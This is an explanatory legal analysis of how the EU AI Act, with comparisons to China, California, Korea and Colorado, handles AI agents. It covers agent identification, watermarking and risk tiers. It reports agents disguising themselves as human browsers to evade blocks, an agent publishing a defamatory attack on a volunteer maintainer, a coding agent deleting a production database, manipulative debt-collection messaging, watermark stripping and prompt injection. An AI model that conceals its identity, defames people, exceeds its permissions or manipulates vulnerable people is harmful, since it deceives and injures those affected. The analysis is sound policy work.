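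Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity shows why a retailer might want to know when it is dealing with an AI agent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent that shops for the user. A browser normally identifies itself to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the agent. Amazon (2025) alleged in a cease-and-desist letter that Perplexity had disguised Comet as Google Chrome, and that when Amazon blocked it in August 2025, Perplexity released a version that bypassed the block within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string in response.

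Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It argued in its complaint, quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, that agents must identify themselves so that Amazon can make sure they pose no risk to its customers. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so a customer who may shop on Amazon may send software to do it.

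No American statute gave Amazon a right to be told that it was dealing with an AI agent, so it relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court found the case close but ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off the site while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the anti-hacking law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and that the agent is a tool, not a person. Comet's agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. On this reasoning, the user is the one who accesses Amazon. The digital-rights group EFF, which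 had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct.

Smith also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminally liable as accomplices to the unauthorised access. The ruling concerns only the meaning of "access" on the evidence before the court. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its agent does, and it does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. The court did not decide whether an agent should identify itself.

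Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*) and lost again on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later it filed an amended complaint, so the dispute over Comet remains unresolved. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that, it may matter a good deal, because the August ruling depended heavily on how the system worked.

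Amazon began blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta, the evening before it filed the amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) says the block was over security, privacy and transparency concerns. Constantin reports that Amazon objected, among other things, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Amazon compared such agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, welcomed Muse.

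A person on the phone wants disclosure to avoid being fooled, while a retailer wants it to decide whom to let in. The Ninth Circuit noted that an accurate user-agent string would have allowed Amazon to block Comet. Amazon has AI shopping tools of its own, and critics fear that it could use a disclosure rule to keep competitors out. That risk doesn't justify letting agents pose as human visitors, but anyone who proposes extending Article 50(1) to websites has to consider what the websites would do with the information.

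### Agent identifiers

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), draws on public information and correspondence with developers to document 30 prominent agents. Most of the agents did not by default tell users or third parties that they were AI. At least six got past websites' defences against bots by using software and network addresses that imitate human browsing. This suggests that providers rarely disclose that an agent is AI when nothing requires it. The survey predates the EU duty, so it does not show that anyone broke the law.

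Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a remedy in two 2024 papers, *Visibility into AI Agents* and *IDs for AI Systems*. Each running instance of an agent would have its own identifier, much as each aircraft has a registration as well as a model name. The identifier would link to a record that might state which system the agent runs on, who operates it, whether it has any safety certification and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted for agents that can do a lot of damage, such as those that move money or contact real people.

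In the Amazon case, the provider might issue an identifier when a customer sends the agent shopping, and the agent would attach it to every request. The shop's server would look up the identifier's record and decide whether to let the agent browse or buy. If the agent then ordered 400 kettles, the shop would know whom to contact. The same identifier could appear as a label in an email or back up a spoken introduction on the phone, so one scheme could serve both people and machines.

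A user-agent string cannot reliably identify an AI agent, because any program can send the same text that Chrome sends. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The agent's provider keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Someone who copies the agent's identifier without having the secret key cannot produce valid new signatures. OpenAI adopted this approach for its ChatGPT agent in 2025.

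Signatures prevent one agent from posing as another, but an agent can still pose as a human by leaving the signature out. A website could refuse all unsigned visitors, but most of them are people. Identifiers will therefore probably spread first where being recognized helps the agent, as it might on shopping sites that welcome agents, and last where it gets the agent blocked. A legal duty to identify agents could change that for established companies, but it would have little effect on operators who already ignore the law. An agent that a malicious web page has tricked into buying something will also send a validly signed order, because the signature shows only where the request came from.

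Privacy is the other main objection. If an agent shows the same identifier everywhere, businesses can combine their records to track its owner's purchases, travel and medical enquiries. A provider could issue a fresh identifier for each website and reveal the owner only when someone has a legal claim. This would protect the owner from tracking by businesses, but the provider would still have a record of everything, so it matters who may see the logs.

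The European Commission has already taken a step towards such a scheme. It wants agents to disclose their identity in a verifiable way as far as this is feasible, and suggests using the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an official app for storing electronic credentials. A wallet could hold proof of who an agent is and what its owner has authorised it to do, so a restaurant could check that an assistant has permission to make a booking. A website could read the same proof, but Article 50(1) does not require an agent to show it, because the provision covers only interactions with natural persons. The legislature would have to extend it to websites, since guidelines cannot.

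## Marking and labelling content that an agent produces

Most people who read an agent's article or look at its pictures never interact with the agent, so Article 50's duty to disclose an interaction does not help them. Article 50(2) requires the provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text to mark the system's outputs in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as artificial. Article 50(4) requires the deployer to add a label that people can see or hear, but only to deepfakes and to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

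A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, and does not require intent to deceive. A realistic picture of an invented street can therefore be a deepfake, but not a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The provider's hidden mark never replaces the deployer's label, because readers cannot see the mark.

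### How the marks work

A provider can mark a file by attaching a signed record to it. Under Content Credentials, an open standard from an industry coalition called C2PA, software records in the file's metadata that an AI system made or processed the file, then signs the record so that later tampering can be detected. The picture itself doesn't change. The record is easy to remove, because a screenshot of the picture doesn't include it.

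Text in a chat window or a web form has nowhere to carry a note that an AI produced it, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and picks one at random. Watermarking replaces the random numbers used for that pick with numbers computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the word choices match them.

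Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A related scheme, proposed by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022, is easier to follow. The key assigns every candidate word a number *r* between 0 and 1, and the model picks the word with the largest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is that word's probability. Over many keys, the model still picks each word with probability *p*. The chosen words have an average *r* of 1/2 in text written without the key, but in watermarked text the average for a chosen word of probability *p* is 1/(1 + *p*). When two words are equally likely, the average *r* of the chosen word is therefore 2/3. When only one word is possible, the average is 1/2, as in unmarked text.

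Evidence of a watermark builds up word by word, and only where the model could have chosen a different word. A long essay has hundreds of such places. Computer code has fewer, because a different word would often break the program, and an order number has none.

### The Code of Practice and the providers' response

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary document drafted by independent experts. It calls for providers to mark content with both signed metadata and a watermark wherever the format allows both. A watermark alone is enough for plain text, and text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words, according to the law firm Paul Weiss) does not need one.

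Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, normally free of charge, and make their watermark detectors work with those of other providers by 2 February 2027. They may restrict the detector for plain text to verified users such as journalists, researchers and authorities, because its results can be misleading. Deployers who sign the Code agree to show an icon with the letters "AI", or an equivalent label, that people notice without clicking. Audio needs a spoken disclaimer or another recognisable sound.

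The European Commission's first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), asked for advice on marking software code and on whether agentic AI called for new measures. The final rules for providers contain no separate measures for agents, and the Commission's guidelines exclude software code from marking.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission's list (2026). The 103 that signed the providers' section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish models that anyone can download, are not on the list. A provider that does not sign must still comply with Article 50(2) and show the authorities that its own measures are adequate.

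Anthropic announced in August that it would mark Claude's output worldwide, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). It had no durable way to limit the marks to Europe. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists text watermarks for its current models and several released before August. The marks apply in Anthropic's coding agent and in the interface other firms use to build agents on Claude. Anyone can check a file for Anthropic's Content Credentials, but only approved organisations can use the text detector.

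A developer who builds an agent can weaken the watermark by accident. Anthropic warns that the watermark on six older Claude models may be unreliable if the developer changes the settings that control how the model picks its words. Others will remove the watermark on purpose. CREATe, a research centre for copyright law, reports that the developer Guillaume Meyer has released a tool that he says strips it from Claude's output. According to Search Engine Journal, the machine-learning researcher Jonas Geiping thinks light paraphrasing isn't enough to remove the watermark from a long document. Someone who runs an agent on a downloaded model may not need to paraphrase, since they control the step where the model picks its words and can leave the watermark out.

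Marks also appear on text that the law exempts from marking. The Commission treats an AI translation as a minor alteration that needs no mark, but Anthropic's watermark appears in translations because Claude chooses every word. If a customer writes a complaint in Polish and has Claude translate it, a detector may flag the translation as AI text even though the grievance and the facts came from the customer.

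### A product recall in six steps

Suppose the shop that sells the €40 kettle learns that the kettle overheats and tells its agent to organise a recall. The agent posts a public safety warning and generates a picture of a kettle with a scorched base. It changes the website's code to stop further sales, fills in a report form for the national safety authority and refunds buyers through the payment service. It also deletes a real buyer's record, which it mistakes for a duplicate, so she can no longer prove her purchase.

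The European Commission reads Article 50(2) as covering an agent's action only if the action results in audio, images, video or text that people can perceive. That excludes browser clicks and the reasoning steps an agent writes for itself.

The safety warning is text about consumer safety, so the shop must label it as AI-generated unless someone with relevant knowledge has checked the facts and the shop publicly takes editorial responsibility. The provider must also watermark it if it is long enough. A 60-word warning would need the shop's visible label but, under the Code, no watermark. Readers would learn that AI wrote the warning, but not whether the kettle is dangerous or whether the shop authorised the recall.

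The rules help the customer most with the picture, where Article 50(2) and 50(4) both work as written. Both layers of marking are possible and required. The shop must also label the picture if viewers could take it for a photograph of a real damaged kettle. A buyer who sees the label knows that the scorched base is not evidence of an accident.

The website code doesn't need a mark. The Commission excludes source code, including comments that form an integral part of it, because it is meant for computers rather than readers to interpret. The code can still be partially watermarked through its comments and arbitrary choices of wording. If the new code accidentally charged some customers twice, a detector might show a programmer that Claude had probably been involved, but the customers would see only the second charge.

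In the report form, names, dates and order numbers fall under the Commission's exclusion for short sequences of letters and numbers, and they have almost no room for a watermark. A 300-word description of the fault is ordinary text, so the provider can and should watermark it if an official will read it. An official with access to the right detector could then find out that AI drafted the description, but not whether anyone at the shop had checked it.

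The Commission also excludes the payment instruction, because it passes from one machine to another. The order fixes the instruction's contents, so there is no choice of wording for a text watermark to use. A developer could attach a signature to the request, but that would identify the agent rather than mark content. The buyer sees €40 arrive and has little reason to care how the instruction was worded.

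Deleting the buyer's order leaves no content to mark. The agent may have used a command in SQL, the usual language for instructing databases, but SQL is on the Commission's list of exclusions, and the buyer would never see the command anyway. She finds out about the deletion when the shop tells her it has no record of her order.

These exclusions suit a rule against deception, but they leave unmarked the two steps in the recall that most directly affect a customer's money and rights. Even full compliance with Article 50(2) would not have saved the buyer's record.

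### The same recall in China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible label on content that might confuse the public and a hidden one in the metadata of generated files. Users who publish AI-generated content on an online platform must declare it. The platform must check the metadata and add its own warning, even when it only suspects that content is synthetic.

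California's AI Transparency Act came into force on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. CREATe calls the two laws very similar, but the California Act covers images, video and audio, not text. Providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users must embed hidden information about a file's origin, let users add a visible label and provide a free detection tool. Large online platforms have their own duties from January 2027.

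| Step in the recall | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety warning | Watermark unless very short; visible label unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes responsibility | Visible label if it might confuse readers; declaration when posted on a platform | Nothing |
| Picture of the kettle | Metadata and watermark; visible label if it is a deepfake | Visible label and metadata; declaration when posted on a platform | Hidden information about origin; visible label optional |
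| Website code | Nothing | No specific rule | Nothing |
| Report form | Watermark on a long passage that a person will read | Possibly a label on a long passage | Nothing |
| Refund | Nothing | No specific rule | Nothing |
| Deleted record | Nothing | No specific rule | Nothing |

China, California and the EU differ on what a hidden mark should contain. In China, the metadata must identify the service provider and include a reference number for the content. California requires the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The EU's Code only encourages providers to record such details. An investigator could therefore trace the picture of the kettle to a particular AI system more easily under the Chinese or Californian rules, but none of the three requires the mark to name the shop.

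### An agent attacks a maintainer

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an article on its own website that attacked Scott Shambaugh by name and accused him of gatekeeping. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. He had rejected the agent's proposal for a small change to make the library faster, because its maintainers want a human behind every new contribution and the task was meant for beginners. The developer Simon Willison described the proposal as clearly AI-generated and noted signs that the agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents (Willison (2026)).

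The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. He apologised and said he had neither commissioned the article nor read it before publication. His account is hard to check. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh thought a person might have ordered the attack, or that it might have grown out of a file describing the agent's personality, which the agent could edit.

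Article 50(4) did not yet apply in February, and the Commission does not ask anyone to label text published before 2 August 2026. If the agent published the same article today, the text would probably be covered, because it appeared on an open website and expressed opinions. It also went beyond one volunteer's decision about one contribution and argued about whether AI agents should be allowed to help build public software. The Commission counts scientific and cultural developments open to debate as matters of public interest.

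The operator would most naturally be the deployer. The European Commission defines a deployer's authority over a system as responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used, and does not require technical control. An operator who gives an agent its own accounts and lets it run fits that description. This should hold even if the operator never chose this particular article, because otherwise the least attentive operators would have the fewest duties.

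He could probably still avoid the labelling duty, because the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use. The Commission says that an activity is professional if it brings a regular economic benefit or is part of someone's business or occupation. Nothing in the operator's account suggests either. One of the Commission's examples of exempt use is a private individual who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media.

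A court might take a narrower view. In the 2003 case *Lindqvist*, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing details about other people on an open website fell outside a comparable exemption in data-protection law. The AI Act's exemption is worded differently, but an attack on a named stranger is hard to describe as purely personal. The operator would have a weaker case under the Act's research exclusion, which covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research. An agent that sends proposals to a working software project is not used solely for research, even if its operator calls it an experiment.

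He could not rely on human editorial control either. The Commission requires a reviewer to examine the substance and at least check the facts, and he says he did not read the article. Somebody must also hold editorial responsibility and publish their contact details, which the anonymous operator had not done.

Ars Technica's coverage of the attack shows why the fact-checking requirement matters. 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that the news site had withdrawn an article containing quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written. If a publisher in the EU used AI text in this way, a journalist's name above the article would not be enough to avoid the label.

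A label on the agent's article probably would not have helped Shambaugh. The agent had already identified itself as an AI in the article and complained that AI agents were unwelcome. Even so, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to the agent's website. This is a rough estimate by the person under attack, but it suggests that readers can know an AI wrote a text and still believe it.

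Shambaugh also wanted to know who was behind the agent, but he could not have learned that from a watermark. Anthropic puts no information about the user into its watermark, and the Commission says that marking should not involve processing information about the content's creator. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so Shambaugh might have needed several detectors to check the article for watermarks, including some that the public cannot use.

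Article 50(4) works as written when a company's agent publishes an unreviewed article about public affairs, because the company must label the article. For a private operator, it works only if the personal-use exemption is read more narrowly. Even then, it would not have helped in the Matplotlib case, because a label would have repeated what the article already disclosed and left the accusations online.

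### Origin, authority and effect

Defenders of these rules can fairly answer that legislators meant labels to reduce deception, not to settle who is responsible for an agent. Agents make that aim more pressing because they can publish without anyone at a keyboard. Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could defame thousands of people. A platform facing that volume cannot investigate every author, but it can scan for machine-readable marks and warn readers. The picture of the scorched kettle also shows that a label can correct a specific false belief, whether a person or an agent took the action.

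Critics can reply that an agent often harms people without deceiving them. The buyer with the deleted record needs to know who let the agent delete it and how to get it back. The European Commission's Code explains that a label tells people content is of artificial origin and is not meant to indicate whether it is trustworthy. *Provenance, Not Proof*, United Nations University's analysis of Anthropic's announcement, makes the narrowness of the marks its main point. Readers cannot conclude from a mark that the shop approved the safety warning, or from a missing mark that a human wrote it.

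The reply is right about actions, but it is a poor reason to weaken the rules on content. Extending Article 50(2) to payments and deletions would not help the buyer either. A notice that her record had been deleted and the name of someone at the shop who could restore it would help her more.

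## Sorting agents into risk tiers by intended purpose

Article 6 of the AI Act sorts AI systems by the purpose their providers intend them for, so an agent's tools and permissions have little effect on its risk tier. An agent that ranks job applicants would face the Act's heaviest duties even if it could only read files. The agent that deleted a buyer's record during the kettle recall would need no safety assessment before sale, because running a shop's customer service is not a high-risk use.

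### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a clinical agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data, which is high-risk under this rule if it meets the legal definition of a medical device.

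The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these fields qualifies only if its intended purpose matches one of the specific uses listed for that field, such as filtering job applications or working out a person's credit score.

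The provider sets the intended purpose in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation, and classifies its own system before selling it. National authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it for misclassifying the system to avoid the high-risk duties.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published them on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

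A system with a listed purpose can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it does one of four limited things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, without replacing them.
- It prepares material for a later assessment.

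A provider that claims an exemption must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work.

A high-risk system stays in that class even if a person has to approve its results. The European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so adding oversight cannot exempt a system from that requirement. This matters for agents because an approval button is one of the easiest features to add.

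### Bans that apply in every tier

Article 5 bans certain practices regardless of a system's risk tier. Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office considers two of the bans "particularly relevant" to agents. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a person's behaviour. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A violation can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

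Suppose a lender tells an agent to recover more overdue payments, and the agent discovers that frightening messages late at night push people in financial trouble into loans they cannot afford. Article 5(1)(b) can apply even though the lender may never have wanted this, because it covers systems that distort people's behaviour without aiming to. The ban on manipulation is less certain to apply, since its text refers to "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques, and a provider could argue that it did not design the techniques the agent used.

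These bans work as written for agents that persuade people to do something seriously harmful to themselves. A refund agent that talks a customer out of €40 probably doesn't cause enough harm to violate the bans. They do not cover the deleted record, because the agent did not distort anybody's decision. They also do not clearly cover an agent that deceives another company's purchasing agent, since the text protects persons.

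A further ban prohibits recruitment agents from using biometric data to infer emotions in the workplace, and the European Commission also applies it to job candidates. The Commission counts facial expressions and the way a person types as biometric data, but not the meaning of the words. A recruitment agent therefore may not score an applicant's nervousness from facial expressions on a video call, but it may look for enthusiasm in a cover letter if it meets the high-risk requirements.

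### A summarising agent starts to rank applicants

Suppose a software firm sells an agent that summarises contracts and meeting notes, and describes it that way in all its materials. The agent is not high-risk. A company buys it and connects it to the folder where its personnel department keeps job applications.

An employee first asks the agent to organise the CVs in a searchable database, which the European Commission gives as an example of an exempt task. The employee then asks for a one-page summary of each applicant, which is harder to classify. Displaying an applicant's employment history unaltered may fall outside the high-risk uses, but a summary leaves things out, and the Commission counts competence profiles that affect who gets shortlisted as high-risk. Finally, the employee asks the agent to rank all forty applicants and name the best five. This is clearly high-risk work, and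 because it also involves profiling the applicants, no exemption is available.

The code, the model and the agent's tools stayed the same from the first request to the last. But from December 2027, the last request will require risk management, data checks, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment. The company may also have become the agent's provider by changing its purpose. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) warns that an organisation can also become a provider by creating its own agent to sift CVs.

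The result is defensible because an unfair ranking harms an applicant equally whatever software produced it. A test based on the agent's code would have missed the change. But somebody has to notice the change. Product law generally rests on the assumption that a purpose changes when a company decides to sell or use something differently, and here it changed when an employee typed a sentence. It is also unclear whether a single request is enough to change a system's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a change of purpose makes a company the provider.

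### The recruitment agent

An agent built for recruitment is easier to classify. It screens and ranks applicants, but it also does routine work that the Commission would exempt if a separate system did it.

| Task | Draft classification if a separate system does it |
|---|---|
| Organising CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Checking a professional licence against an official register | Exempt |
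| Scheduling interviews and sending reminders | Exempt |
| Acknowledging applications by email | Exempt |
| Deciding which qualifications a job requires | High-risk |
| Ranking applicants or scoring their answers | High-risk |
| Turning background checks into risk scores | High-risk, with no exemption because it involves profiling |
| Improving a CV at the applicant's own request | Outside Annex III |

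The European Commission treats connected components as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. It expressly extends this to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The Commission would therefore not let a provider split its recruitment agent into modules and claim exemptions for most of them. The high-risk duties would apply to the whole agent, including the part that manages the calendar.

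The draft isn't entirely consistent on this point. Another paragraph denies the exemption to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that the actions must together serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, this could strip an ordinary scheduling tool of its exemption as soon as an agent used it. Elsewhere the Commission protects genuinely separable functions. The Commission needs to reconcile these passages in the final version, but neither reading changes the result for the recruitment agent. Article 6 and Annex III work as written in that case, because the provider can tell which duties apply and those duties protect the applicants.

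### General-purpose agents and disclaimers

Many agents are built for more than one job. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it was unsettled whether a provider could keep such an agent out of the high-risk class simply by describing a harmless purpose.

Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding use in hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent sorting CVs. The provider has to describe the limits clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials.

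Under the draft, a firm that sells an office agent "for any task" has to meet the high-risk requirements or say plainly which tasks it excludes. This prevents providers from avoiding the high-risk duties by being vague, as they could if classification depended only on whether they mentioned hiring.

But an office agent whose documents all exclude hiring can still rank applicants when somebody asks it to. The Commission's test depends on how the provider describes and presents the system, and does not require a technical block. Nannini and colleagues suggest that providers who cannot predict how customers will use a platform restrict its purpose both by contract and technically. A provider could refuse to connect its agent to recruitment software, for example, although a shared folder of CVs is hard to tell apart from other folders.

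A provider could also challenge the strict reading in court. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and the Commission notes that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. The provider could object that the draft uses foreseeability to bring the same uses back in. The Commission has a reasonable answer if the provider advertised the agent for every kind of work, because the provider then specified a very wide purpose, but a weaker one if the provider simply failed to mention hiring.

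The draft may treat too many personal assistants as high-risk. The European Commission classifies a tool as high-risk if an online platform uses it to rank self-employed service providers for consumers, because the ranking affects their access to work. A personal assistant does much the same thing when a user asks it to find the best electrician in town. One household's choice makes little difference to an electrician, but an assistant with millions of users could affect who gets work across a city. The draft does not discuss this case, so providers cannot be sure whether everyday recommendations make a personal assistant high-risk.

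Classification was a problem before agents became common. In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI tried to sort 106 business uses of AI under the proposed Act and could not clearly classify about 40% of them. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the Act's final text and the Commission's worked examples. Those examples should settle many borderline cases in fields such as hiring, but they help less with an agent that has no fixed purpose to compare with them.

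Article 6 therefore works for general-purpose agents only as the draft guidelines reinterpret it, and only if customers respect the limits that providers set.

### The coding agent with production access

A coding agent with access to a company's live systems could delete a customer database in seconds, as one did in 2025, whereas a biased recruitment agent might do its damage over years of hiring. Yet Annex III does not list writing and deploying software, so the high-risk duties usually don't apply to the coding agent.

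The obvious exception is critical infrastructure, where Nannini and colleagues marked agents for IT operations as high-risk. The European Commission has since proposed a much narrower reading of Annex III, which covers AI used as a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and an EU country must have formally identified the operator as critical.

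In a cloud computing centre run by such an operator, an AI system that controls the fire alarm is high-risk. Systems that optimise the network, predict its load or manage fault reports are not, and neither are systems used solely for cybersecurity. A coding agent that can erase the data of thousands of the centre's customers would probably not be high-risk either, because it does not protect anything physical.

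There is a good argument for treating the recruitment agent more strictly than the coding agent. A company that lets an agent change the company's database will bear much of the loss if something goes wrong, so it has good reason to keep backups. A rejected applicant cannot inspect the ranking or insist on a better system, and may never learn that a system was used. The European Commission cites this imbalance of power and information to explain why Annex III includes recruitment. Annex III covers situations in which people depend on someone else's decision, and was not meant to rank software by how much damage it can do.

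This argument is much weaker when the database contains other people's orders, bookings or medical appointments. Those people depend on the company too, and they had no say in whether it let an agent delete records.

### The gap below high-risk

Nannini and colleagues looked for another law that would require a provider to make a standalone agent safe before selling it, but found none.

The General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe, but its definition of a product does not mention standalone software. Legislators did include software in the new Product Liability Directive, which they negotiated at about the same time, so the omission looks deliberate. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the regulation probably does not cover an agent that isn't part of a physical consumer product.

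The Cyber Resilience Act does cover standalone software, but its requirements concern security. The provider must guard against attacks such as planting instructions on a web page to trick a coding agent into deleting a database. The requirements are of little use if the agent deletes the same database because it misread a legitimate instruction, since there is no attack to prevent.

By contrast, Recital 166 of the AI Act describes the General Product Safety Regulation as a safety net for AI systems that are not high-risk. But it refers to AI systems "related to products", which leaves open whether software alone is a product. A recital also cannot extend the scope of a different law.

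Other EU laws partly fill this gap. The GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data against accidental loss and destruction, so the shop had a duty to protect the buyer's record before its agent deleted it. That duty applies to the organisation handling the data and does not require the agent's provider to test the agent before sale. The new Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026, but it only provides compensation after harm occurs. It also excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes, so a family could claim for photographs that a faulty agent destroyed, but the shop could not claim for its order database.

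The Commission can't close this gap alone. It reviews Annex III every year and can add high-risk uses without a full new law, but Article 7 limits it to uses within the eight existing fields, which don't include software development. Article 6 therefore fails for the coding agent, since a provider can comply with it fully without doing anything to reduce the risk of accidental deletion.

### High-impact AI in South Korea and consequential decisions in Colorado

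South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places special duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that are used in listed fields and may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The fields include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring and loans. A company can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact.

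Colorado passed its AI law in 2024 and has since postponed and revised it. The law applies when AI plays a significant part in a consequential decision about a person, such as one about employment, lending, housing, insurance or health care. It has no list of infrastructure.

| Agent | European Union | South Korea | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agent | High-risk | High-impact if it significantly affects applicants' rights | Covered if it significantly influences the decision |
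| Summarising agent that a company uses to rank applicants | High-risk once its purpose has changed | Same test as the recruitment agent | Same test as the recruitment agent |
| Agent that helps run a drinking-water plant | High-risk only as a safety component at an operator identified as critical | High-impact if it may significantly affect life or safety | Not covered |
| Coding agent that can delete a shop's database | Usually not high-risk | Usually not high-impact | Not covered |

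South Korea's definition refers to the field in which people use a system, so less depends on how the provider describes the system's purpose, and a disclaimer should be less useful. The definition also seems better suited to an agent at a water plant, because it does not require the system to be a safety component. But none of the three laws would normally cover the coding agent. Classifying systems by actual use or by their effect on a decision, instead of by intended purpose, does not help if the law lists no field or decision that matches the harm.

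### Classifying agents by what they can do

Agents could be sorted by their tools and permissions, how easily their actions can be reversed, and how much they do without approval. The idea of looking at tools and permissions comes from Gardhouse and Oueslati. Nannini and colleagues note that the OECD, an international economic organisation, has proposed describing agents by their autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact.

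Nannini and colleagues also sketch a scheme for agents already running. It has four levels, which for a refund agent might be retail, complaints, refunds and one particular payment. Each action takes its risk rating from the levels above it. The software then adjusts the rating using live information, such as how confident the model is and who would be affected, and decides how much human oversight the action needs. It might let a €40 refund through automatically but hold a €4,000 refund for an employee. The scheme is meant to organise human oversight and would leave the Act's tiers in place.

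Classifying agents by their permissions would take account of a shop raising its agent's refund limit, which the Act's tiers do not. It would also match how agents cause harm. *Operationalising Trust*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, notes that a drawback of giving a model tools is that its hallucinations (false information it makes up) "can now have real negative consequences".

Classifying agents by their permissions instead of their purpose, however, would produce some bad results. An agent that reads CVs and returns a ranked list needs almost no permissions, so it would rank near the bottom of the scale even though it can keep people from getting jobs. A provider would also struggle to classify its agent before sale, because the deployer usually sets the permissions and can change them every week. A firm could spread dangerous permissions over several agents so that each one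 stayed below the threshold, unless regulators assessed the agents together, as the Commission proposes to do for recruitment systems.

Reversibility is even harder to assess in advance. Nobody can unsend an email, so a rule covering every agent that can take irreversible actions would include almost every personal assistant. But a company with good backups may be able to restore a deleted database within an hour. Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on how the company has set up its systems, which the agent's provider may know nothing about.

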